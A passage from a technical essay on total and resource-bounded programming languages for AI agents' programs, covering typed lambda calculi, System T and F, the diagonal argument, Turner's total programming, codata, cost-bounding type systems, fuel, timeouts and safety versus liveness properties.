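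More functions become definable if the input may have a larger type than the output. Nguyễn (2019), in *Typed λ-calculi and superclasses of regular transductions*, gives the example $\lambda n.\,n\,\overline{2}$, where $\overline{2}$ is the numeral 2. This term computes $2^n$ if the input numeral iterates functions on $o \to o$ instead of functions on $o$. The output is an ordinary numeral of type Nat, so the same term can't take it as input. A second exponential needs an input of a still larger type. Programs can therefore compute a tower of exponentials of any fixed height, but each height requires a new program with larger types. Subtraction can't be defined, whatever types its two inputs have. Nguyễn leaves open the problem of describing exactly which functions are definable in this way.

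### Text in the pure calculus

Strings have a similar encoding. A string is a term that takes a starting value and a step function, then goes through the characters and updates the value at each one. A program reads a string by supplying both, and the type of the running value is part of the program. Hillebrand and Kanellakis (1996), in *On the Expressive Power of Simply Typed and Let-Polymorphic Lambda Calculi*, proved that the yes/no tests written this way recognize exactly the regular languages. These are the sets of strings that can be recognized by a finite automaton, a machine that reads one character at a time and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in.

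To turn an automaton with $k$ states into a term, represent each state by a function that takes $k$ arguments and returns one of them. The initial state is the starting value, and the step function looks up the next state. (The term reads the string backwards, so one begins with an automaton for the reversed strings, which always exists.)

To prove the converse, we interpret $o$ as a set with two elements. Every simple type then denotes a finite set, because there are finitely many functions between two finite sets. Strings therefore denote only finitely many elements at the program's input type. The program gives the same answer on any two strings that denote the same element, so these elements can serve as the states of an automaton that agrees with the program on every string.

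An agent limited to the pure calculus could check that a date has the form 2026-12-05, or that a message contains the word "refund" or has an even number of quotation marks. It could not check that the brackets in a JSON message match, because brackets can nest to any depth and a fixed number of states can track only a limited depth. It also could not check that two names are equal if the names can be arbitrarily long.

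Subtraction is missing for the same reason. At any given input type, some two numerals $m < m'$ must denote the same element. A test for $a \le b$ would have to accept $m \le m$ and reject $m' \le m$, but it must give the same result in both cases. Subtraction that stops at zero would provide such a test, since $a \le b$ exactly when $a - b$ is 0.

Programs that return text at the fixed type are also limited. Blum and Ong cite a theorem of Marek Zaionc that lists the basic operations on strings over the letters $a$ and $b$. A program can ignore its inputs and return a fixed string, return one of its inputs, join two strings, replace every $a$ by one string and every $b$ by another, and cut a string off at its first $b$. All other definable functions are combinations of these. Such functions can fill in a template or escape special characters, but they cannot sort a list of names.

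A small addition to the language can greatly increase what it can express. Hillebrand and Kanellakis add an unlimited supply of labels and a test for whether two labels are equal. If each character of the input carries its own label, a program can use the labels to count and to compare positions. Every program still halts, and the tests it can express depend on the order of its type, which measures how deeply arrows nest to the left. Programs of order 4 express exactly the tests that a computer can decide in polynomial time. Order 5 corresponds to polynomial space, order 6 to exponential time, and so on upward.

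Usable languages therefore add primitives. Hillebrand (1994), in *Finite Model Theory in the Simply Typed Lambda Calculus*, says this is common practice because the calculus has "very limited" power over Church numerals. The designer of an agent's language could supply subtraction, string comparison and a JSON parser as constants.

### Bounded loops, System T and System F

The designer can add a loop whose number of passes is known when it starts, instead of adding missing functions one at a time. For numbers, this is primitive recursion, which defines $f(0)$ directly and $f(n+1)$ from $n$ and $f(n)$. For example, the predecessor function has $f(0) = 0$ and $f(n+1) = n$, and applying it repeatedly gives subtraction. Such loops can express sorting, parsing and finite graph search, even if the value carried from one pass to the next can only be a number or other plain data.

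The standard example of a halting function beyond their reach is Ackermann's. It takes a row number $m$ and a number $n$. Row 0 adds 1 to $n$, and every later row starts from 1 and applies the row before it $n+1$ times, which the exponent expresses here:

$$A_0(n) = n+1 \qquad\quad A_{m+1}(n) = A_m^{\,n+1}(1)$$

The recursion ends because each row calls only the row before it, and only finitely many times. The values grow very quickly: $A_1(n)$ is $n+2$, $A_2(n)$ is $2n+3$, $A_3(n)$ is $2^{n+3}-3$, and $A_4(2)$ has 19,729 digits. Computing each row takes one more level of nested loops than the row before. Any one program has a fixed depth of nesting, so the Ackermann function eventually exceeds its output.

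System T, which Kurt Gödel published in 1958, removes this limit by letting the running value be a function. *System T of Higher-Order Recursion*, a chapter of a textbook by the computer scientist Robert Harper, defines Ackermann's function with a loop that climbs from one row to the next. In Python, the same construction looks like this:

```python
def next_row(f):
    def row(n):
        y = f(1)
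        for _ in range(n):
            y = f(y)
        return y
    return row

def ackermann(m, n):
    f = lambda k: k + 1      # row 0
    for _ in range(m):
        f = next_row(f)      # the running value is a function
    return f(n)
```

The number of passes in both loops is fixed when they start, so a plan language with bounded loops may already be this strong if its variables can hold functions. System T can define a function on the natural numbers exactly when the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of those numbers, are enough to prove that the function is total, meaning that it returns a result for every input.

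System F, which Jean-Yves Girard (1972) and John Reynolds (1974) discovered independently, lets a program take types as arguments. A numeral now has the type $\forall\alpha.\,(\alpha \to \alpha) \to \alpha \to \alpha$ and can iterate functions on any type, so the output of one exponential can be the input of the next. A variable of type $\forall\alpha.\,\alpha \to \alpha$ can be applied to itself, but every program still halts. System F can express exactly the functions that are provably total in second-order arithmetic, which also allows statements about all sets of numbers (Saurin 2024, *Expressiveness of System F*). In exchange, the programmer has to write type annotations, because no algorithm can infer the missing ones in every case.

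Dependent type theories, on which the proof assistants Coq and Agda are based, go further by letting types depend on values. A type can describe lists of length 3 or express a theorem, and a function can require a proof that its recursion ends. Which functions such a theory can define depends on its axioms and on its universes, which are types whose elements are types.

### The diagonal argument

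This ladder has no top. Let $L$ be any language in which every program halts, and number its programs. (To a computer, a program's text is already a large number.) Suppose $L$ contains its own evaluator, a program $\text{eval}(p, x)$ that returns the output of program number $p$ on input $x$. Then $L$ also contains the program

$$d(p) = \text{eval}(p,p) + 1$$

because this only adds 1 to the evaluator's result. As a program in $L$, $d$ has a number, say $k$. Running $d$ on its own number gives

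$$d(k) \;=\; \text{eval}(k,k) + 1 \;=\; d(k) + 1$$

The first equation is the definition of $d$. The second holds because $\text{eval}(k,k)$ is the output of program $k$ on input $k$, and program $k$ is $d$. Since every program in $L$ halts, $d(k)$ is a number, and no number equals itself plus one. So $L$ can't contain its own evaluator. The same definition causes no contradiction in Python because $d(k)$ never returns.

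The evaluator halts on every input, since it runs only programs that halt and can return 0 for a number that isn't a program. It therefore computes a total function that can be written in Python but not in $L$. This is a stronger result than the halting problem gave, which was only that a checker must reject some halting programs. Those programs might all have had equivalents that the checker accepts, but the diagonal argument shows that for any checker, some computable total functions have no accepted program.

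McBride (2003), in *on termination*, a message to a Haskell mailing list, adds that one can always extend $L$ to a larger total language that contains the evaluator for $L$. The larger language lacks its own evaluator. An agent's runtime could use a hierarchy of such languages to let one program run another, as long as each program runs only code from a lower level.

The missing evaluator limits $L$ less than it might seem to. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, points out that the argument against an evaluator does not rule out writing a compiler for $L$ in $L$, because a compiler translates programs without running them. An agent could use $L$ to generate or translate programs in $L$ and have the runtime execute them.

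$L$ can also contain an evaluator that stops without an answer if it uses up a fixed number of steps, called its fuel. In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, Greg Brown built a program of this kind that simplifies System T expressions within System T. Fuel prevents the contradiction because, if $d$ returns 0 whenever the evaluator runs out of fuel, running $d$ on its own number uses up the fuel, however much there is, and returns 0.

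### Typed self-interpreters

Ding and Zhang recount in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* that many researchers thought the diagonal argument ruled out self-interpreters in every strongly normalizing calculus. Then Brown and Palsberg (2016) presented a self-interpreter for F-omega in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*. F-omega extends System F with functions from types to types, and every program in it halts.

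They explain that the type checker blocks the diagonal step. In $\text{eval}(p,p)$, the same number serves as both a program and that program's input. If a program's code instead carries the program's type, the two roles require different types, and $d$ is no longer well typed.

In a 2016 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, the mathematician Andrej Bauer showed that practically any total language with numbers and pairs, including System T, has a self-interpreter under Brown and Palsberg's definition. Bauer concedes that he "abused" the definition. His construction suggests that it is too permissive to capture what people usually want from an interpreter.

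For agents, the original argument still applies because a language model produces plain text. If F-omega contained a program that turned the text of any function on numbers into typed code, combining it with the self-interpreter would give the $\text{eval}$ that can't exist. The step from text to typed code must therefore happen outside the language, in the runtime.

### How much longer programs can get

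A function may have programs in $L$ that are all too long to be practical. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that there is no computable limit on how much longer these programs must be than a Python program for the same function. For any computable function $g$, however fast it grows, some function that $L$ can express has a Python program of some length $s$, while all its programs in $L$ are longer than $g(s)$.

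The proof reuses the diagonal trick. For $g(s) = 2^s$, it constructs a Python program that contains a number $k$. Given an input $i$, the program lists all programs in $L$ of at most $2^k$ characters, runs the $i$-th one on $i$ and adds 1 to the result. If $i$ is past the end of the list, it returns 0. The number $k$ takes only a few digits to write, so for a large enough $k$ the whole Python program has at most $k$ characters.

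The resulting function differs from the one computed by each program on the list, so no program in $L$ of at most $2^k$ characters computes it. A longer program in $L$ does, because the function is 0 for all but finitely many inputs and a finite table covers the rest. The same construction works for any increasing computable $g$.

Longer programs require an agent to generate more tokens, but the theorem doesn't establish how much longer an ordinary program becomes in $L$. The function in the proof is constructed only to have no short program in $L$, and its short Python program would take far too long to run.

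### Turner's case for total programming

David Turner, who designed the functional language Miranda, argued that programmers lose little by giving up general recursion. He proposed the idea in 1995 and developed it in *Total Functional Programming* (2004). His language has three restrictions. Every built-in operation must return a result, so he defines 0/0 as 0. A recursive type may not mention itself to the left of a function arrow. Each recursive call must take a part of the function's original argument, such as the rest of a list or a branch of a tree.

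Turner estimated, from experience rather than a count, that around 80% of the algorithms he and his colleagues ordinarily wrote already obeyed the rule on recursion. Many of the others can be rewritten to obey it just by adding an intermediate data structure. Quicksort breaks the rule because it splits a list into two new lists and sorts each one. Treesort arranges the items in a tree and then recurses into its branches, which the rule allows, and a suitable version makes exactly the same comparisons as quicksort. Fast exponentiation breaks the rule by halving the exponent at each step, but it can recurse over the list of the exponent's binary digits instead.

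He found Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor hard to express naturally. For such cases he offered what he called a sledgehammer: compute an upper bound on the number of steps, pass it along as an extra argument and count down. In Python, this gives

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    for _ in range(b):       # b passes are always enough
        if b == 0:
            break
        a, b = b, a % b
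    return a
```

The remainder falls by at least 1 on each pass, so the original value of $b$ bounds the number of passes. This method works for any algorithm whose running time has a bound that the language can compute. Such algorithms lose nothing essential, but the programmer has to find the bound. Turner conjectured that, with practice, a programmer could always find a more natural version that is just as efficient.

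Programs in a total language are easier to reason about. In an ordinary functional language, one can't assume that $e - e = 0$, because evaluating $e$ might never finish. In a total language the equation always holds, and the implementation may evaluate expressions in whatever order is fastest. Turner described a choice between security, where all programs are known to terminate, and universality, where a language can express every terminating program but also some that run forever. Early language designers chose universality, and he thought it might be time to reconsider.

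Working programmers don't often need the functions that the diagonal argument shows such a language cannot express, so the argument doesn't refute Turner. The stronger objection is practical, because in an agent, a language model trained mostly on unrestricted code has to restructure the remaining 20% or so of algorithms.

### Processes that run forever

Some programs are supposed to run indefinitely. *Data and Codata* (sigfpe, 2007) describes BlooP, a toy language from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in which programmers must fix the number of passes of every loop in advance. Nobody could write an operating system in BlooP, because an operating system should run until the user shuts it down. So should an agent that watches an inbox and drafts a reply to each message.

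Turner's solution was to separate data, which is always finite, from codata, which may be infinite. An operating system becomes a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses. Functions that consume data must still recurse on smaller parts. Functions that produce codata may call themselves forever, but they must output a piece of the result before each call. The Fibonacci numbers are a simple example, written here as a Python generator:

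```python
def fibonacci():
    a, b = 0, 1
    while True:
        yield a              # output before the next pass
        a, b = b, a + b
```

The loop never ends, but it always produces the next number within finitely many steps of a request. This property is called productivity, and it takes the place of termination for codata. For the inbox agent, productivity would mean always producing the next draft in finite time once a message has arrived.

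Separating data from codata prevents some familiar mistakes. A function that counts the items in a stream might never return, so the language rejects it. The language also rejects a loop that passes on only the even numbers in a stream, because if the stream contains only odd numbers, the consumer waits forever for the first output. In *Ensuring Termination in ESFP*, Telford and Turner require the compiler to enforce the rules for both data and codata.

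A simple check for productivity, like one for termination, rejects some harmless programs. The well-known functional program for listing the primes filters a stream, and Turner notes that rewriting it to satisfy his rule means coding in a bound on the gap between consecutive primes. Even experts can get productivity wrong. In *Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes*, Gibbons (2025) reports that a textbook's hint for proving a different primes program productive was incorrect.

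### Recursion as an effect

With codata, a total language can also describe a computation that may never finish. In 2005 Venanzio Capretta proposed a type in which a computation is either $\text{now}\;v$, which has finished with the value $v$, or $\text{later}\;c$, where $c$ is the rest of the computation. A computation that never finishes is an endless sequence of laters. The sequence is productive, so the language accepts it.

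McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* treats a recursive call as an effect, much like a call to a tool. A recursive function becomes a finite description of which calls it needs for a given input and what to do with each answer. Carrying out the calls is a separate step, which can be done in several ways. The runtime can allow a fixed amount of fuel and report failure when it runs out; adding fuel never turns a success into a failure. The runtime can also translate the calls into Capretta's laters and continue for as long as someone wants to wait. Or the programmer can prove that the calls always end and obtain an ordinary total function.

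McBride uses this method to describe the run of an arbitrary Turing machine inside the total language Agda. He concludes that the difference between total and partial languages "is in what you can promise", not in what you can do. This is right about descriptions, but to execute an endless description, something outside the language must keep requesting the next step. For an agent, the runtime does this. The program's type then guarantees only that each step ends, but the runtime can stop between steps, record what has happened or ask the user whether to continue.

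### The payment and the page search

Task B, retrying a payment until it succeeds, has no program in any total language, but the diagonal argument isn't the reason. If the bank has cancelled the card, the Python program doesn't return a result either. Moving from System T to System F or to dependent types therefore doesn't help. The designer has to change what the program promises, and the change shows in its type:

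$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{capped} &: \text{Nat} \to \text{Invoice} \to \text{Receipt or failure}\\
\text{delayed} &: \text{Invoice} \to \text{Delay Receipt}
\end{aligned}
$$

The capped version takes a maximum number of attempts and needs only a bounded loop. The delayed version makes one attempt per step and returns either a receipt or the rest of the computation. The runtime then decides whether to try again.

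For task C, following links until a given page turns up, the answer depends on what the agent knows about the site. If it knows the site has at most $N$ pages, a bounded loop with a record of visited pages can search all of them. If the site is finite but of unknown size, the Python version with such a record halts, but a total program has no known bound for its loop. The total program must halt for every sequence of pages the server might return, including an endless calendar, so it needs a limit on the number of fetches.

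The search needs no limit if it is written as codata. It outputs each page as it fetches it and adds the page's links to the end of its queue, while the runtime checks the output for the target. If links lead from the starting page to the target, it appears after finitely many fetches. If the target isn't there and the site is endless, searching can never establish that the target is missing. Unrestricted Python has the same limitation, and the Python program for task C would keep running without reporting anything.

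## Why guaranteed termination is not a bound on cost

Typing can guarantee that a program halts after a finite number of steps, but those steps can still take longer than anyone could wait. Even the simply typed lambda calculus, which is too weak to subtract one number from another, has one-line programs that no computer will ever finish.

### A tower of exponentials

The shortest examples use nothing but the Church numeral $\overline{2} = \lambda f.\lambda x.\,f(f\,x)$, which applies a function twice. Applied to itself, it gives

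$$\overline{2}\;\overline{2}\;\to\;\lambda x.\,\overline{2}\,(\overline{2}\,x)$$

The inner $\overline{2}\,x$ applies $x$ twice, and the outer $\overline{2}$ repeats that, so $x$ acts four times and the result is the numeral 4. In the same way, any numeral $\overline{n}$ applied to $\overline{2}$ doubles $n$ times and gives $2^n$. Application groups to the left, so each 2 added on the right raises 2 to the power of the number reached so far:

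$$
\begin{aligned}
\overline{2}\;\overline{2} &= \overline{4}\\
\overline{2}\;\overline{2}\;\overline{2} &= \overline{4}\;\overline{2} = \overline{16}\\
\overline{2}\;\overline{2}\;\overline{2}\;\overline{2} &= \overline{16}\;\overline{2} = \overline{65{,}536}\\
\overline{2}\;\overline{2}\;\overline{2}\;\overline{2}\;\overline{2} &= \overline{65{,}536}\;\overline{2} = \overline{2^{65{,}536}}
\end{aligned}
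$$

The last numeral contains one $f$ for every unit, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The case with four 2s still runs in Python:

```python
two = lambda f: lambda x: f(f(x))
two(two)(two)(two)(lambda n: n + 1)(0)    # 65536
```

With a fifth `two`, Python soon stops because the calls nest too deeply. An interpreter with no limit on call depth would have to perform $2^{65{,}536}$ additions.

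These terms are well typed, even though they look like the forbidden $x\,x$, because each 2 is a separate copy with its own type. Let $\tau_0$ be the base type $o$ and let $\tau_{k+1} = \tau_k \to \tau_k$. The rightmost 2 has type $\tau_2$, which is $(o \to o) \to o \to o$. The 2 to its left has type $\tau_3$, a function from $\tau_2$ to $\tau_2$, and so on up to $\tau_6$ for the leftmost of five. In $\lambda x.\,x\,x$, a single variable would need two of these types at once, so the checker rejects $(\lambda x.\,x\,x)\,\overline{2}$ even though it would reduce to $\overline{2}\;\overline{2}$, which the checker accepts.

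### Statman's theorem

Some of the computation here is due to the length of the answer. But Statman (1979), in *The typed λ-calculus is not elementary recursive*, proved that no shortcut for evaluating programs works in general, even when the answer is a single truth value, such as whether the resulting number is even.

The theorem concerns the problem of deciding whether two closed typed terms are equal, meaning that they reduce to the same normal form. A procedure is elementary if its running time on inputs of length $n$ stays below

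$$2^{2^{\cdot^{\cdot^{2^{n}}}}}$$

for some fixed number of 2s. Statman showed that no elementary procedure decides equality, so a tower of any fixed height is too low. Running a program that returns true or false is a special case, because it amounts to asking whether the program equals the term for "true". Nguyễn (2023), in *Simply typed convertibility is TOWER-complete even for safe lambda-terms*, proves that this special case is already non-elementary.

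Statman's proof translates statements about sets into typed lambda terms. The sets form a sequence that starts with {true, false}, and each later set contains all the subsets of the one before it. Their sizes are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and $2^{65{,}536}$, the same tower as before. Albert Meyer had shown that deciding statements of the form "for every member of this set, there is a member of that one such that ..." takes non-elementary time. Statman turned each such statement into a typed term that reduces to "true" exactly when the statement holds. A fast evaluator for typed terms would therefore decide these statements faster than Meyer proved possible. As Blum and Ong recount, Harry Mairson and Ralph Loader later simplified the translation by having the term loop over a list of each set's members.

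The types do give an upper bound on running time, which Nguyễn derives by reducing all the redexes in a term at once, in repeated rounds. Each round lowers the height of the tallest redex type by at least one and makes the term at most exponentially larger. If that height starts at $d$, the program finishes after at most $d$ rounds, in time bounded by a tower of $d$ exponentials. A checker could compute this bound before the program starts, but for most values of $d$ it would be too large to be useful.

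Limiting the order of the types (how deeply arrows nest to the left) lowers the tower of exponentials. Nguyễn cites Kazushige Terui's result that evaluating programs that return true or false takes exponential time in the program's length at order 4 and doubly exponential time at order 6. A runtime could impose such a limit, but even at order 4 the running time can exceed any budget.

Terms with very long reductions are common among random simply typed terms. In the worst case, a term of order $k$ has a reduction as long as a tower of $k$ exponentials in its size. *Almost Every Simply Typed Lambda-Term Has a Long Beta-Reduction Sequence* (Asada, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the number of variables and of arguments per function stays below a constant, almost every large term of order up to $k$ has a reduction as long as a tower of $k-1$ exponentials. This is because a large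 enough random term almost surely contains a small term with a very long reduction. The theorem is weak evidence about agents, because a model doesn't write random terms. It also concerns the longest possible reduction, which a sensible interpreter may avoid.

### Ordinary loops

Even without higher-order functions, a program that is guaranteed to halt can take too long to be useful. A language that allows only loops over finite lists still accepts ten nested loops over a list of 1,000 items. Those loops make $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ iterations, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion iterations per second.

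Two nested loops are enough to make a program expensive if the loop body calls a language model. Comparing every pair among 1,000 documents takes 499,500 calls, which cost almost $5,000 at one cent each. An agent could easily write this program in good faith when a user asks it to find duplicates.

A single loop is just as dangerous if its data grows:

```python
items = ["x"]
for _ in range(40):
    items = items + items
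```

After 40 passes the list has about a trillion entries. Hoffmann (2026), in *LFPL*, gives the same program as two recursive functions on numbers. The function $\text{double}$ adds 2 for every 1 in its input, and $\text{exp}$ applies $\text{double}$ to its own previous result:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{double}(0) &= 0 & \text{double}(n+1) &= \text{double}(n) + 2\\
\text{exp}(0) &= 1 & \text{exp}(n+1) &= \text{double}(\text{exp}(n))
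\end{aligned}
$$

Both recursions pass Turner's test for total programs, since each call works on a smaller number. But $\text{exp}(n)$, which is itself the result of a recursion, determines how long $\text{double}$ runs.

### Types that bound time

Several type systems prevent this kind of growth and thereby rule out every program that takes more than polynomial time. Polynomial time means at most about $n^k$ steps on an input of size $n$, for some fixed $k$.

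#### Safe recursion

Bellantoni and Cook's *A New Recursion-Theoretic Characterization of the Polytime Functions* divides the inputs of every function, which are binary strings, into normal and safe ones, separated by a semicolon, as in $f(x;\,a)$. A function may recurse over a normal input, one digit at a time, but may put the result of a recursive call only in a safe position. Values can move from normal to safe positions but not back, so the result of one recursion cannot control the length of another.

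Take a function $\text{join}(x;\,y)$ that recurses over $x$ and attaches its digits to $y$. Write $sv$ for the string $v$ with one more digit, and compare two definitions that use it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{repeat}(w, sv) &= \text{join}(w;\,\text{repeat}(w, v)) && \text{accepted}\\
\text{exp}(sv) &= \text{join}(\text{exp}(v);\,\text{exp}(v)) && \text{rejected}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first attaches one copy of $w$ for each digit of $v$, so the output's length is about the product of the lengths of $v$ and $w$. The second passes the recursive result as the argument that $\text{join}$ recurses on, so the output doubles in length with every digit. The functions that can be built under these rules with only normal inputs are exactly those computable in polynomial time.

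The rules also reject harmless programs. Danner and Royer (2007), in *Two algorithms in search of a type-system*, point to insertion sort, which sorts the rest of a list and then inserts the first item in its place:

$$\text{sort}(a :: \ell) = \text{insert}(a, \text{sort}(\ell))$$

The rules forbid the textbook sorting program because its function $\text{insert}$ recurses over the list that $\text{sort}$ has just produced, even though the output has the same length as the input. A programmer can still sort lists in this system by writing a different program.

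#### Light linear logic

Jean-Yves Girard's light linear logic restricts copying instead of recursion. A function of type $A \multimap B$ uses its argument once, and only an argument marked with ! may serve several times. The numeral 2 applies its function twice, so its type is

$$!(A \multimap A) \multimap \S(A \multimap A)$$

The marker § on the output means that no later function may copy it. Iterating a function requires its output to have the same type as its input, and here the markers differ. The term $\overline{2}\;\overline{2}$ has no type, so the tower fails at its first step.

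Insertion sort has the same problem. Inserting an item is already an iteration, so its result carries a marker that stops the outer loop from repeating the insertion. *Soft lambda-calculus* presents a related system and uses insertion sort to show that this system permits nested recursions that light affine logic, a close variant of Girard's system, does not. Programmers can sometimes work around the limit. Schimanski describes a "pull-out trick" that restructures certain algorithms on data that never grows, so that programs in light affine logic can iterate them.

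#### Non-size-increasing types

In 1999 Martin Hofmann designed LFPL, a language that accepts insertion sort directly. It has a type written $\Diamond$, whose values are called diamonds by Hoffmann (a different person) in *LFPL*, a modern account of the language. Adding an item to a list uses up one diamond, and taking the list apart returns it. A program may use each variable at most once, so it can't copy a diamond, and it has no way to make one.

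List reversal shows how the checker works. The function below takes a list and an accumulator $\ell$ and moves items from one to the other. In the second line, $r$ stands for the result of the recursion on the tail $t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{rev}(\text{nil}) &= \lambda \ell.\,\ell\\
\text{rev}(\text{cons}(d, x, t)) &= \lambda \ell.\; r\,(\text{cons}(d, x, \ell))
\end{aligned}
$$

Let $L(A)$ be the type of lists of items of type $A$. The checker handles the second line as follows:

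1. Taking the list apart provides $d : \Diamond$, $x : A$ and $r : L(A) \multimap L(A)$. The abstraction adds $\ell : L(A)$.
2. The operation cons needs a diamond, an item and a list. It uses up $d$, $x$ and $\ell$, and $\text{cons}(d, x, \ell)$ has type $L(A)$.
3. Applying $r$ to this list gives another $L(A)$, so the whole line has type $L(A) \multimap L(A)$.

The checker accepts this definition because each variable occurs once. It would reject a version that put every item in twice, because that version would contain $\text{cons}(d, x, \text{cons}(d, x, \ell))$, which uses the diamond $d$ twice. The recursive step also may not use variables from outside, because it runs many times and would use the same outside diamond on every pass.

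As a result, an output list is never longer than the input lists combined. Hoffmann gives a machine-checked proof that every LFPL program has a polynomial bound on its cost. LFPL accepts insertion sort because $\text{insert}$ builds its longer list with the diamond that came with the new item. But it rejects $\text{double}$, even when the program calls it only once and it takes linear time. It would also reject a page search that adds every link it finds to a queue, unless the caller supplied the diamonds in advance.

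#### Amortized resource analysis

A guarantee of polynomial time still allows ten nested loops over $n$ items, since $n^{10}$ is a polynomial. To set a budget, the user needs the actual formula for the time bound. *Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis* (Hoffmann and Jost, 2022) surveys a method that grew out of LFPL and computes such formulas.

The method attaches numbers to types instead of restricting recursion. In the type $L^p(A)$, each item of the list carries $p$ units of credit, which the program spends as it works through the list. Consider a function that appends one list to another, and let $c$ be the memory that one new list cell takes up. The analysis infers

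$$\text{append} : L^{c}(A) \times L^{0}(A) \to L^{0}(A)$$

so the cost is $c$ for each item of the first list and nothing for the second. To find such numbers, the checker first writes unknowns in their place. Every operation in the program then contributes an inequality, for example that the credit from one item must cover one new cell, and a standard solver for linear inequalities does the rest. The same procedure can count processor time. On a simple embedded processor, its bounds were less than 34% above the worst running time that anyone measured.

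The first version, from 2003, found only linear bounds. Later versions found polynomial bounds but still failed on some natural programs. One of them could bound quicksort and append separately, but not a program that appends two lists and sorts the result. That program's resource use includes the product of the two lists' lengths, and the annotations could not express products until a further extension added them.

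Tool calls limit all these methods because the size of a tool's answer is unknown beforehand. A search may return three records or three million. *A tier-based typed programming language characterizing Feasible Functionals* (2021) notes that earlier languages with oracle calls made the programmer state a maximum size for each answer inside a loop, and calls this impractical. Danner and Royer's language allows oracle calls without such a maximum, but its time bounds are formulas that depend on the size of the answers. An agent's runtime can turn such a formula into a number only after the answers arrive, or if each tool has a cap on its output.

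### Fuel, gas and timeouts

A runtime can also stop a running program when it uses up its fuel (an allowance of steps or calls) or reaches a timeout (a limit on elapsed time). Neither limit requires a type system, and both can stop any program in any language, including the ten nested loops, the payment program that retries forever, and $\Omega$. They therefore control cost better than a proof of termination does.

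Fuel always stops a program at the same point if the inputs and tool answers are the same, whereas the point at which a timeout stops it also depends on how busy the machine is. But fuel that counts only the program's own steps doesn't run down while the program waits for a tool, so an agent's runtime usually needs a timeout as well. The Linux kernel applies its limit before it admits an eBPF program (a small program that runs inside the kernel), by capping the number of instructions its checker will examine.

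Gas is fuel that users pay for. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, run on other people's computers, and charging for each step keeps attackers from clogging those computers with endless work. Hoffmann and Jost explain that users often have to pay for a transaction's gas in advance without knowing what is in the contract's memory. Researchers have therefore used amortized analysis to predict the gas cost. Gas already ensures that every contract stops, but users still want to know the cost before they run one.

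### Task A, stopped halfway

Suppose task A has to email 400 customers about overdue invoices. Each reminder uses 4 units of fuel and the runtime allows 1,000, so the program stops after 250 emails. If the agent runs it again from the start, the same 250 people get a second reminder and the other 150 still get none. Stopping between two related effects can be worse, for instance when the program has charged a card but not yet recorded the payment.

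A termination proof doesn't prevent this, since Task A would have halted after 1,600 units. If a runtime has only a proof that its programs halt, it must either keep a limit and cut some of them off, or drop the limit and risk waiting 30 trillion years. A cost bound helps. In Hoffmann and Jost's system, the programmer can mark a cost with an expression called tick, and with a tick of 4 for each reminder, the list gets the type $L^4(\text{Customer})$. The runtime counts 400 customers and refuses to start, before any email goes out, because 1,000 units are too few. For a loop this simple, the runtime could just multiply the number of customers by 4 without the type system. The type system becomes useful when functions build new lists and pass them to other loops.

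A program with enough fuel can still stop halfway if the network fails or the machine loses power. Databases have long handled such failures by grouping changes into transactions. If a program stops in the middle of a transaction, the database undoes the changes made so far in that transaction. The blockchain Ethereum also undoes a transaction's changes if it runs out of gas, but the user still pays for the gas.

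Transactions are a good answer to the objection that fuel leaves work half done, as long as the effects are reversible. Sending an email isn't reversible, but the runtime can collect emails in an outbox and send them only after the program has finished. If it gives each email an identifier and records which ones have gone out, it can resume after a crash with few or no duplicates. Holding effects back works for task A, where no later step depends on an earlier email, but not for task B, where the program must see whether one payment attempt failed before it makes the next.

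Static termination guarantees that a result exists, even without a bound on the resources needed to compute it. With fuel, the same program can return an answer on one runtime and "out of fuel" on another, whereas in a total language the result doesn't depend on a budget. This matters most in proof assistants, where a term of the right type counts as a proof even if nobody runs it. Users of most agent scripts gain nothing from knowing that an answer exists, because they want the answer itself.

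Fuel is therefore enough when stopping a program early wastes only the fuel it has used. This is true of programs that only read and compute, and of programs whose effects the runtime can undo, delay until the end or safely repeat. Most of the scripts in Anthropic's guide, which collect data from several sources and return a summary, are of this kind. The runtime needs a cost bound before the program starts if the program must carry out several irreversible effects and choose each one based on the result of the previous one, or if someone has to approve the cost in advance. A terminating language makes such a bound easier to find because every loop already has a limit, but the runtime still has to calculate the bound and compare it with the budget.

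## Which safety properties depend on termination

Most guarantees people want for an agent's program rule out specific actions, such as deleting the wrong file, emailing a customer twice or overspending its budget. None of these guarantees depends on whether the program halts, because a program can loop forever without doing any of these things. Termination matters for a smaller group of guarantees, and even then it often helps only when combined with another assumption, such as a limit on the size of the program's input.

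### Safety and liveness

A requirement that something bad never happens is a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state of a program that halts repeats forever. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set. Let $\sigma$ be a run, $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states, $\alpha$ any finite sequence of states and $\beta$ any infinite one. Then

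$$
\begin{aligned}
P \text{ is a safety property if}\quad & \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\,\beta \notin P\\
P \text{ is a liveness property if}\quad & \forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\,\beta \in P
\end{aligned}
$$

A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the run could still continue in a way that satisfies it.

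Termination is a liveness property. However long a program has been running, it might still halt at the next step. But "the program halts within 1,000 steps" is a safety property, because a program that is still running after step 1,000 has violated it for good. The same difference appears one level up, in the agent's outer loop:

| Requirement | Kind | When a violation shows |
|---|---|---|
| The program has only permitted effects | Safety | At the first forbidden effect |
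| The program halts within $k$ steps | Safety | At step $k+1$ |
| The program halts | Liveness | Never |
| The agent makes at most 50 passes | Safety | At pass 51 |
| The agent eventually stops | Liveness | Never |

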